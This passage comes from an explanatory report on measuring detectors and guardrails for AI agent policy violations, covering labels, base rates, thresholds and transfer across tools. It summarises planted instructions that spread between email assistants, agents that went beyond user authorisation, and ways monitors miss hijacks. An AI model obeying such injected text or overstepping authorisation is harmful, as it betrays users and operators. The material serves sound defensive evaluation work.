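- Both are in the same half, which has probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and the violating one happens to score higher, which it does half the time.

AUROC = *a*² + *a*(1 − *a*) = *a*

If the labels match in 70% of sessions, the AUROC on the true label is 0.70, although it is still 1.00 on the stand-in.

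This result shows what can happen, but many stand-ins are better than that. Xiao also shows that the two AUROCs must be close if violating sessions have nearly the same score distribution under both labels, and permitted sessions do too. Checking this requires a sample of sessions with both labels, which DonkeyRail's stored data doesn't provide.

Xiao therefore measured the behaviour directly in a chain of three email assistants. The planted text told each assistant to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Xiao counted the first assistant's reply as harmful if the next two assistants both did the sum. Each was given a new ticket number, so neither could succeed by copying an old answer. In two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, DonkeyRail's AUROC for separating harmful replies from failed attacks was 0.79 and 0.72. None of these replies contained the roleplay phrase.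 With the two experiments pooled, the AUROC for separating harmful replies from legitimate ones was 0.53, close to chance. Many of the legitimate replies quoted or reused emails at the user's request. The emails differed from those in DonkeyRail's original test, so the labels may not explain the whole drop from 0.998.

### When identical transcripts need opposite verdicts

Xiao's other argument concerns permission. Two sessions can have identical transcripts but different policies, one that allows the action and one that forbids it. A detector that reads only the transcript, and always gives the same answer to the same input, must be wrong in one of the two sessions.

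Random guessing doesn't help. If the detector answers "permitted" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in the permitted session and 1 − *p* in the forbidden one, so its average accuracy over the pair is always (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2. Xiao illustrated the proof with 64 pairs of identical contact summaries. Giving the same answer every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and looking up the policy was right in all 128. These numbers follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they provide no evidence about real detectors.

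The shop could face the same problem. Suppose supervisors can approve refunds above $100 and record their approval in a separate staff system. Two customers each write that a manager has promised a full refund on a $400 coffee machine. In both sessions, the agent looks up the order, requests a $400 refund and gets back "accepted". A supervisor had approved only the first refund. The traces are the same apart from names and order numbers, and both include the customer's claim.

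A larger model or more training on traces can't help a detector tell approved refunds from unapproved ones, because the trace doesn't show whether a refund was approved. The detector could learn that most such refunds have approval, but if 95 of every 100 did, always answering "permitted" would be right 95% of the time and catch none of the five violations. Both the detector and the person who labels the data need the approval record as well as the trace. Otherwise, they have to guess.

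Contradictory labels also occur in published data. Shang and colleagues examined the 12,000 pairs on which Wen and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B. Of these, 49 were in groups with identical inputs but conflicting labels. In another 207, in their judgment, the visible information supported the opposite label. Many more lacked information needed for a decision. Only 4,640 had both enough visible information to decide the case and a label that agreed with it.

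Shang and colleagues' own detector, a version of the open model Qwen3-14B, scored 90.8% on all 12,000 pairs and 97.0% on the selected 4,640. Some of this rise is automatic because the selection removed pairs whose labels contradicted the visible evidence. Still, the results suggest that some of the errors attributed to PolicyGuard-4B may come from the benchmark.

### Selecting cases and tuning on the test

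Scores also depend on which cases researchers leave out. For their own test sets, Shang and colleagues started with 2,160 candidate sessions. They kept a session only if the rule checker reached a definite verdict and a human reviewer approved the label Sonnet 5 had proposed. If the reviewer rejected the label, they discarded the session instead of correcting the label. After they also balanced the two classes, 1,374 sessions remained.

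A reviewer later labelled 100 of these sessions without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 98 of them. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent with at least one person's reading. But the filter had already removed the unclear sessions, which real agents will also produce. The detector's scores on these test sets therefore apply to cases where code can decide whether a violation occurred.

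A detector's score also loses value if its developers use the test data to make choices. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 57 traces, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 89% on average by luck, and the team would probably choose it. On new traces, it would score about 80%. In practice, different prompts tend to fail on the same traces, which reduces the inflation, but choosing the best score still favours lucky results.

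Shang and colleagues disclose a case of this kind. They tested their detector on VIOLA, an outside benchmark of policy violations by groups of agents, which has a Test set and a Dev set of 57 traces each. Their detector classifies single calls, but VIOLA's labels apply to whole traces, so they needed an adapter to split each trace into calls and combine the detector's outputs. They developed the adapter on Test, used it unchanged on Dev, and pooled the results. Half of the traces behind the published score had therefore been used to develop the adapter.

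On the pooled traces, the trained detector missed 18 of 96 violating traces and wrongly flagged 12 of 18 permitted ones. Before training, the model missed 26 and wrongly flagged 11. Both versions used the same adapter, so tuning is more likely to have raised both scores than to have caused the difference between them. Separate results for Dev would give a fairer estimate, though an imprecise one, with only 57 traces. Shang and colleagues also chose their prompts for Wen and colleagues' benchmark after seeing evaluation results, so they describe those scores as diagnostics.

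### What a label set should document

Anyone who wants to trust a detector's score needs to know the following about its labels:

- the exact text of the rules, and how the labellers handled cases that the text left open;
- whether a violation means an attempt, a completed tool call or a change in the final state, and whether the label records this directly or uses a stand-in;
- what information the labellers had and what the detector had, including approvals, account status and other facts stored outside the trace;
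- who or what wrote each label, how often independent labellers agreed, and how they settled disagreements;
- how many cases the researchers discarded, and why;
- which cases they used to write prompts, choose thresholds or build adapters.

A "violation" label for the $400 refund should therefore come with the result of a search for the supervisor's approval. If nobody searched, the label should be "unknown".

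## What does a detection score mean when violations are rare?

Even with correct labels, the shop's test doesn't show what share of its detector's alerts will be right in daily use. Half of the 200 test sessions contained a refund above the limit. Among real customers, the share might be one session in 500, and the detector would then raise mostly false alerts, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

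### From a balanced test to daily use

Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of sessions that contain a violation. Write TPR (true-positive rate) for recall and FPR for the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, πN contain a violation, and the detector flags πN × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N sessions are permitted, and it flags (1 − π)N × FPR of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

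precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The shop's detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 sessions in a month and 20 of them contain a violation. The detector flags 18 of those 20 and about 200 of the 9,980 permitted sessions. Only 18 of the 218 alerts are correct, a precision of 8%, compared with 98% on the balanced test.

| Prevalence | Correct alerts per 10,000 sessions | False alerts per 10,000 sessions | Precision |
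|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 200 | 1% |

Even if the detector caught all 20 violations, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. For half of the alerts to be right at the current recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. The AUROC wouldn't reflect this, because it compares violating sessions with permitted ones regardless of how many there are of each.

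Alerts with a precision of 8% can still help an analyst find violations. An analyst who reads all 218 flagged sessions finds 18 violations, but would probably find none in 218 sessions chosen at random. However, the shop has to pay for the reading, and it shouldn't use the alerts to refuse refunds automatically when eleven out of twelve are wrong.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alerts would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, about 98% of its alerts would be false.

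Axelsson also cited studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, so Axelsson had to assume that security staff would react the same way.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to detectors of hijacked agents. They first audited eleven evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that also contained normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a threshold-free measure such as AUROC. The researchers found the eleven through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed others.

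They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical work, which its creators generated with a Llama model. Of these, 5,536 are hijacked, 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 are hard negatives (permitted sessions that look like violations) and 1,500 are failed attacks. They also used recorded runs of five language models from AgentDojo. After they removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, 2,294 hijacked traces and 392 benign ones remained, so 85% of this set was hijacked. They used AgentDojo mainly to test whether detectors trained on AgentDrift transfer to another benchmark, and found that the ones they tested did not.

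The following four detectors range from simple counts to the full text of a trace:

- The behavioural detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a score. It uses ten features, such as the number of steps, the share of calls that write or send something, and the average length of tool results.
- The combined detector uses the same ten features plus the number of calls to each known tool.
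- The sequence detector is a small recurrent network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The text detector weighs the words and word pairs in every step, including the planted instructions.

The team fixed each threshold before looking at test data, choosing the score that 80% of the hijacked traces in the training set reached. The figures below are for AgentDrift's standard test set, which has 831 hijacked and 825 permitted traces. Precision is calculated as if 2% of traces were hijacked.

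| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004, or one correct alert in 250. The sequence detector does better, mostly because it flags far fewer permitted traces. But it caught only 68% of the hijacked test traces with a threshold meant to catch 80%, so a threshold chosen on training data can miss its target even when the test data come from the same source.

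The text detector's score is poor evidence that it would detect a hijacked agent outside AgentDrift, even though the detector looks like an exception. Each category of AgentDrift trace follows its own template, so the detector could separate the categories by their wording.

The researchers calculated precision at a 2% hijack rate from the recall and false-positive rate they measured on a roughly balanced test set, without running the detectors on a stream of sessions in which 2% were hijacked. The calculation is sound as long as hijacked and ordinary sessions in real traffic get scores similar to those of the same kind in the test set. The real hijack rate is unknown, so they calculated results for assumed rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

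To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision at a given prevalence for every threshold, then averaged the values, weighting each by the recall gained at that threshold. The combined detector's average is 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random scores would average about 0.02 at 2% prevalence, so the combined detector is still far better than chance.

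### Which permitted sessions are in the test

The false-positive rate in the formula is itself an average over different kinds of permitted session. Abbasi and colleagues found that the combined detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary traces but 38.7% of its hard negatives. If *h* is the share of hard negatives among the permitted traces, then:

FPR = (1 − *h*) × 0.118 + *h* × 0.387

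Hard negatives made up 27% of the permitted test traces, which gives the overall false positive rate of 0.19 and the precision of 0.076 at 2% prevalence. At the same prevalence, precision would have been 0.117 with no hard negatives and 0.039 with only hard negatives. The published precision of the same detector at the same threshold can therefore vary threefold, depending on which permitted traces its developers include.

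In the shop, a hard negative might be a $400 refund that a supervisor approved. Such refunds could be rare in most months but common after a product recall. The detector's precision would then fall, even though neither the agent nor the detector had changed.

The combined detector also flagged 21.8% of AgentDrift's failed attacks, but the precision figures exclude these alerts. They would count as false alarms if the labels did not treat failed attempts as violations.

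### When violations are common

Some agents break rules in most of their sessions. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that companies offering agents put down a deposit, which is used to pay users if a recorded session breaks a stated promise. To test how many violations code can find in such records, the researchers had three language models label whether each session contained one and used the majority label.

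| Benchmark | Agent's language model | Runs with at least one violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (customer service) | GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 of 164 | 75% |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 of 163 | 93% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | GLM-5.2 | 8 of 60 | 13% |

τ³-bench's policies contain many obligations, such as getting the customer's confirmation before making a change, and a single lapse makes the whole run a violation. Hua and colleagues suggest that the rate on ClawsBench is lower because GLM-5.2 is a more capable model. The tasks, rules and surrounding software also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the model contributed.

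The labels are also uncertain. Two people checked 30 runs from each benchmark, and their agreed labels matched the majority label in 27 cases on τ³-bench and 24 on ClawsBench. The 20% disagreement on ClawsBench is larger than the 13% of runs labelled as violations, so the true violation rate there could be quite different. On τ³-bench, even a 10% error rate would leave violations in well over half of the runs.

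When most runs contain violations, precision overstates how well a detector works. When the agent ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hua and colleagues' checks on the original records flagged 29 of the 151 violating runs and one of the 12 compliant ones. Precision was 97%, although the checks missed four out of five violations. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 93%.

When violations are common, the danger is in the sessions without an alert. If the shop's detector kept its recall of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 0.02 on those 163 runs, it would leave about 27 unflagged, and 15 of those would be violations. In the shop's month of 10,000 sessions, only two of the roughly 9,780 unflagged sessions would be violations.

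An operator therefore needs an estimate of its own prevalence. The direct way is to label a random sample of sessions, but a sample of 500 would contain one violation on average if the rate were 0.2%. Another way is to work backwards from the share of sessions that the detector flags:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the shop's month, the detector flagged 2.18% of sessions, which gives an estimated prevalence of (0.0218 − 0.02) / 0.88, or about 0.2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. With the same number of alerts, it would be about 0.4% if the actual false-positive rate were 1.8% instead of 2%, and it would be negative if the rate were 2.2%.

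### Small test sets

Recall and false-positive rates are estimates from a limited number of cases. AgentGuardian, the access-rule system that Abaev and colleagues tested, caught 18 of 20 violations, which is a recall of 90%. An exact 95% confidence interval shows which true recalls are reasonably compatible with that result. Its lower end is the recall *p* at which catching 18 or more of 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

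P(18 or more of 20 caught, if recall is *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.683

The upper end is the recall at which catching 18 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, and that is 0.988. The same method gives the other intervals in this table:

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian, violations caught (18 of 20) | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| AgentGuardian, benign runs rejected (8 of 80) | 10% | 4% to 19% |
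| Shop's detector, violations flagged (90 of 100) | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| Shop's detector, permitted sessions flagged (2 of 100) | 2% | 0.2% to 7% |

AgentGuardian caught all ten violations in its research assistant and eight of ten in its IT help desk. With so few cases, this difference is not evidence that it works better for one application than the other. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of ten extends down to 69%, which is below the 80% detection rate in the help desk.

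For the shop, the uncertainty about false alarms matters most. At a prevalence of 0.2% and a recall of 0.90, precision would range from 43% at the lower end of the false-positive rate's interval to 2.5% at the upper end, so the 8% calculated earlier is very uncertain. The shop can reduce this uncertainty because permitted sessions are easy to collect. If it ran the detector on about 1,660 of them without a false alarm, it could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.18%, the level at which half of its alerts would be right.

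The same limit applies to the text detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested. It flagged none of 825 permitted traces, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At a 2% prevalence, they could therefore guarantee a precision of only 0.771, rather than the 1.000 they observed.

Discarding data makes these intervals wider. An earlier version of the team's study simulated rare attacks by discarding most of the hijacked traces until 2% remained. For the combined detector, the interval around average precision was 2.46 times as wide as when the team kept every trace and put the prevalence into the formula.

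Exact intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but test cases often aren't. Ten traces of one task under slightly different attacks may all succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated traces. For AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling 117 groups of traces that share a user task, instead of treating more than 2,600 traces as independent. No interval corrects for differences between test violations and those in real use. Abaev and colleagues wrote their 20 violations themselves, and their interval covers only the chance variation in sampling violations of that kind.

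### False alarms per call and per session

Some guardrails judge each tool call and others judge a whole session, and their false-positive rates aren't comparable. Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted calls, and a typical session has 40 calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a permitted session is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

Errors in one session are rarely independent, because an agent may repeat a harmless action that the judge tends to flag. False alarms then concentrate in fewer sessions. If 0.5% of calls trigger a false alarm and each session has 40 calls, the share of sessions with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 0.5%, if every call in an affected session triggers one, to 20%, if no session has more than one. An evaluation should therefore measure this share directly.

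Prevalence is lower when the unit is a single call instead of a session. If each of the shop's 20 violating sessions contains one forbidden call among 40, there are 20 forbidden calls in 400,000. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest makes 18 correct blocks and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 0.9%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures from a deployed guardrail. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a judge decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. If errors were independent, about 15% of sessions with 40 calls and about 55% of sessions with 200 calls would contain a false block.

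Anthropic also tested the judge on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17% of them through. If this means nine misses, the exact confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. Anthropic therefore knows the false-positive rate fairly precisely but the miss rate only roughly, because dangerous actions in real sessions are hard to collect. The judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but those cases are weak evidence of how well it catches an agent that does too much while trying to help.

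### Rates calculated from a curve

Software can also miscalculate a false-positive rate. Xiao found such an error in the published results for DonkeyRail, the detector of planted instructions that spread between email assistants. To find the rate at a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail's public code should have counted the permitted cases that scored at least 0.5. Instead, it estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the stored curve's points at the two nearest thresholds.

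A straight line between points on the curve can give a badly wrong false-positive rate, because the rate on a finite test set changes in steps. Suppose a detector scores suspected violations 0.98 and all other messages 0.02, and 1.5% of permitted messages get the higher score. The false-positive rate is then 1.5% at a threshold of 0.98 and 100% at 0.02, since every message scores at least 0.02. A straight line between those two points gives a rate of about 51% at a threshold of 0.5, but the actual rate is 1.5% there and at every other threshold between the two scores.

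One version of DonkeyRail was a simple yes-or-no rule of this type. Its published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but Xiao counted 23 false positives out of 1,500, or 1.5%. The straight-line method reproduced the published figures for all 21 versions. Counting directly changed at least the false-positive rate for 19 of them and changed recall for the other two. Most detectors produce many different scores, which keeps the error smaller. For the main version of DonkeyRail, counting directly lowered the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 1.9%.

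The error would have changed the whole assessment of the yes-or-no rule. With a recall of 0.997 and a prevalence of 2%, the published false-positive rate implies a precision of 4%, while the counted rate implies 57%. The error didn't affect the AUROC. The corrected rates still rely on DonkeyRail's stand-in labels.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what errors cost. If a missed violation costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false, the expected cost per session is:

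cost = π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false

Suppose a missed refund costs the shop $300 more than one it catches in time, and reviewing a false alarm costs $5. The table compares three invented thresholds over 10,000 sessions. The low threshold has a recall of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, the middle one has 0.90 and 0.02, and the high one has 0.60 and 0.002.

| Violations in 10,000 sessions | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | No detector |
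|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,010 | $1,060 | **$340** | $600 |
| 20 | $5,110 | **$1,600** | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| 200 | **$6,100** | $6,980 | $24,100 | $60,000 |

The cheapest threshold is different in each row. With only two violations, the middle threshold costs the shop more than having no detector. Advani set the threshold for Trajectory Guard by maximizing F1 on a balanced test, a method that accounts for neither the costs nor the real prevalence of violations.

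If the detector's score is a reliable probability, there is a shortcut. For a session with a probability *p* of containing a violation, ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. An alert is cheaper whenever:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With the shop's costs, this is 5/305, so the shop should review any session with more than a 1.6% chance of containing a violation. But a score of 0.8 rarely means an 80% chance. A detector trained on data that was half violations will give scores far too high for traffic with few violations.

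The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A low threshold is more practical when the first response causes little disruption. The shop could hold a suspicious refund for a colleague to check instead of refusing it, if its guardrail runs before the payment.

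Anthropic's auto mode uses two responses of this kind. A fast first check, told to block when in doubt, flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions. Only flagged calls go to a slower check that reasons about them. Together, the two checks flag 0.4% of harmless calls and miss 17% of the overreaching actions. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second check would raise precision from about 1% to 17%, but it would also let through more than twice as many dangerous actions.

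When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls, so a session that reaches the limit sooner probably has some other problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the same limits and reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested, including a study with 1,053 paid testers. This comparison matters when choosing a threshold because people who approve every action by hand also make mistakes. Before auto mode, users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic says that people who see many requests stop paying close attention.

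Because of that loss of attention, the harm from false alarms isn't proportional to their number. If 200 false alerts make the shop's analyst careless enough to dismiss a third of the real ones, the analyst acts on 12 of the 20 violations instead of 18. The detector's recall is still 0.90, but the recall of the detector and analyst together is 0.60.

A threshold chosen on one set of sessions can also fail on another. Xiao set DonkeyRail's threshold to allow at most three false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, and it produced none. When the request wording and email formats changed, the detector flagged 15 of 192 new replies written by GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 written by GPT-6.1 Sol. With the stricter threshold, the detector also caught only one of 19 harmful Luna replies, down from 11. The shop should therefore check the false-alarm rate on its own recent sessions before it acts on any alert,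 and again whenever its products, tools or prompts change.

### What to report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that developers publish precision at several stated attack rates and describe the permitted sessions behind it. Together with the errors above, this suggests that a report on a detector should include:

- the four counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correctly ignored cases at the threshold in use, counted directly rather than read off a curve;
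- the prevalence in the test set, the prevalence expected in use and the evidence for that expectation;
- precision and the number of alerts per 1,000 sessions at several plausible prevalences;
- separate false-positive rates for ordinary sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks;
- confidence intervals that account for groups of related cases;
- whether each rate refers to calls or sessions, and how many calls a typical session has;
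- how the developers chose the threshold, on which data, and what costs they assumed;
- what happens after an alert, and how many alerts the people responsible can read.

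## Does a detector trained on one set of tools and tasks work on another?

The shop's detector learned from one agent, with one set of tools and one range of customer requests, and all of these change over time. Transfer means keeping detection accuracy after such a change. How well a detector transfers depends on what is new:

- a task, such as exchanging a faulty item with the tools the agent already has;
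- a tool, such as one that issues store credit;
- a domain, such as booking travel for the shop's staff, which usually brings new tasks and new tools together;
- the underlying model, if the shop replaces the language model inside its agent;
- a benchmark, which can change all of the above, as well as how researchers produced the traces and what they counted as a violation.

Trained detectors have done well in some of these tests and no better than chance in others.

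### Tool coverage

Abbasi and colleagues use a measure called tool coverage, written κ, to describe how familiar the tools in a test set are. It is the share of tool calls whose tool also appeared in training:

κ = (test calls to tools that appeared in training) / (all test calls)

A tool counts as familiar if it appears in at least one benign training trace, and coverage is the share of calls that go to familiar tools. Suppose the shop adds a store-credit tool, and 150 of the agent's next 1,000 calls go to it. If the rest go to familiar tools, coverage is 0.85. Because coverage is based on calls, one heavily used new tool lowers it more than ten rarely used ones.

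Coverage also depends only on tool names. If the shop renamed its refund tool, every refund would count as an unfamiliar call. Coverage would not change if the tool kept its name but began accepting larger amounts.

### New tasks with familiar tools

Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors worked about as well on new tasks. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark, and tested them on 35 tasks left out of training. The AUROC of the combined detector, which uses behavioural features and tool counts, rose by 0.023. The AUROC of the sequence detector, which uses the tool names in order, fell by 0.020. The confidence intervals for both changes included zero.

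The researchers also checked whether the detectors had memorised the fictional people and companies in the traces. In AgentDrift's standard split, 99.3% of test traces share their names, contacts and dates with training traces. Keeping these details separate between training and test traces did not measurably lower the AUROC in any of 25 comparisons.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a much larger drop on new tasks. The paper tests a detector for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Abbasi and colleagues call this detector MCPShield. One version uses only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from the exact arguments. Another uses the text of the arguments and responses. Zavrak tested both on RAS-Eval, first with a random split of the sessions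 and then with no task shared between training and test.

| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes this to different RAS-Eval tasks using different tools. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, so the detector can learn which combinations of tools went with attacks and recognise them in the test set. It can also recognise a repeated call by the number computed from its arguments, but that number has no meaning for a new call.

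All tasks within an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so tool names are less informative about the task, and tool coverage stays at 1 when the tasks are new. A regression that used only tool counts had an AUROC of 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the standard test. The difference in how the benchmarks share tools across tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. But Abbasi and colleagues found that none of the eleven evaluations they audited, including Zavrak's, reported tool coverage for every split, so it isn't clear how much of MCPShield's drop came from unfamiliar tools.

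The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Zavrak held out about 16 of 80 tasks and the metadata score had a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs. The text version may also be partly recognising one language model's style, as Zavrak acknowledges, which would make its score too high. All of RAS-Eval's attacks target GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions come from eight models.

### New tools

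To test the effect of new tools alone, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tools from the detectors at test time. They left the traces unchanged and kept the thresholds chosen on training data.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
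| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The behavioural detector learns nothing about individual tools, so hiding their names had no effect on it. It was the worst of the three detectors when all the tools were familiar, but the best when all of them were new. A team that chose the sequence detector for its high score on familiar tools would have the worst of the three if all its tools changed.

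As coverage fell, the combined detector's AUROC declined gradually, from 0.853 at a coverage of 0.775 to 0.825 at 0.483 and 0.800 at 0.225. It therefore lost its advantage over the behavioural detector between coverages of 0.775 and 0.483. The sequence detector fell below the combined one in the same range. If the shop's traces resembled AgentDrift's, the more complex detectors would probably still outperform the behavioural one at the shop's coverage of 0.85.

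Abbasi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested on the fifth. The domains share no tools, so coverage was zero. The behavioural detector's AUROC did not change measurably in any domain. The sequence detector's AUROC fell from between 0.915 and 0.966 when the domains were in its training data to between 0.639 and 0.736 when they were held out.

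Few real changes are this extreme, since a company's new agent will often share some tools with its old one. In tests that held out one part of AgentDojo at a time, the combined detector did not consistently do worse than the behavioural one. The reversal is well supported for AgentDrift but may not hold elsewhere.

### Why unfamiliar tools mislead a detector

The combined detector goes wrong in a way that is easy to follow, because it is a weighted sum:

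logit = (weighted tool counts) + (weighted behavioural features) + constant

The logit is the logarithm of the odds that the detector assigns to a hijack. A trace that uses only new tools passes through the detector as follows:

1. The detector has a count for each tool it saw in training and none for the new ones, so every count is zero.
2. Software rescales each count by subtracting the tool's average in training and dividing by its standard deviation. A count of zero therefore becomes a negative number.
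3. The detector multiplies these numbers by the tools' weights and adds them up. The total is the same for every trace that uses only new tools.

The total is the same for all these traces, so only the behavioural features can rank them. But the weights on those features were fitted alongside the tool counts, so they cover only what the counts left unexplained. In the held-out domains, these weights ranked traces worse than the weights of the behavioural detector, which was fitted without tool counts.

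The total also raises every score in the held-out domains. On average, the tool counts add nothing to the logit of a training trace, but they added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the logit of every held-out trace, which multiplies the predicted odds of a hijack by 5.2 to 6.7. A trace that would otherwise get a 20% predicted chance of being hijacked would get 57% to 63%, just because its tools are new.

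The sequence detector represents each tool by a learned list of numbers, with one extra list for unknown tools. No training trace contains an unknown tool, so the detector never learns useful values for that list. In the held-out domains, the tool inputs raised the average logit of permitted traces by 6.5 compared with permitted training traces, which multiplies the odds by about 680. On the standard test, the difference was 0.5.

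### What dropout can repair

Abbasi and colleagues reduced both problems with dropout, which hides some inputs during training so that the detector learns to work without them. For the sequence detector, they gave each tool name a 20% chance of being replaced with "unknown". For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero.

When all tools were familiar, the sequence detector's AUROC was 0.943 with dropout and 0.936 without it, so dropout did not lower it. When no tools were familiar, the AUROC was 0.794 with dropout and 0.674 without it. With dropout, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 at every level of coverage.

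Dropout can't give a detector information about what a new tool does. In every held-out domain, the sequence detector with dropout ranked traces worse than the behavioural detector. The combined detector with dropout ranked them almost exactly as the behavioural detector did, so it had mostly learned to ignore the missing counts. For the shop, dropout would make a store-credit call less likely to raise a false alarm, but the detector would still have no information that store credit is worth money.

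### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A detector can rank sessions perfectly and still raise false alarms on all the permitted ones. Suppose permitted sessions score 1, 2 and 3, violating sessions score 5, 6 and 7, and the threshold is 4. If a change of domain adds 4 to every score, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1. But the permitted sessions now score 5, 6 and 7, so they all raise alerts.

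Abbasi and colleagues found similar shifts even in a detector whose inputs were all trained. This embedding detector, their reimplementation of a published design called DriftNet, uses a language model to convert the text of each step into numbers. It converts a new tool's name like any other text, so it has no "unknown" entry. It ranked traces in held-out domains well, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959.

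The detector's threshold still failed in all five domains. The false-positive rate rose from 0.001 on the standard test to 0.046 in medical work, 0.049 in coding and 0.106 in web browsing. In the other two domains, the detector missed too many hijacks, with a recall of 0.345 in banking and 0.620 in email. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be above 90% at the standard test's error rates. At the web-browsing false-positive rate, precision would be at most 16%, even if the detector caught every hijack.

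The obvious fix is to choose a new threshold using local sessions. Abbasi and colleagues did this without labels, setting the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of 200 traces from the new domain as it had flagged on the standard test. This lowered the combined detector's false-positive rate in the held-out domains from 0.50–0.72 to 0.22–0.31.

Recalibration controls the number of alerts, but it can't change which sessions score highest. With an assumed hijack rate of 2%, the sequence detector's recall after recalibration was only 0.12 to 0.27. It ranked sessions poorly in new domains, so most of its limited alerts flagged sessions that hadn't been hijacked. Labelled local sessions would give a better threshold, but they would improve the ranking only if the shop also retrained the detector.

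### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

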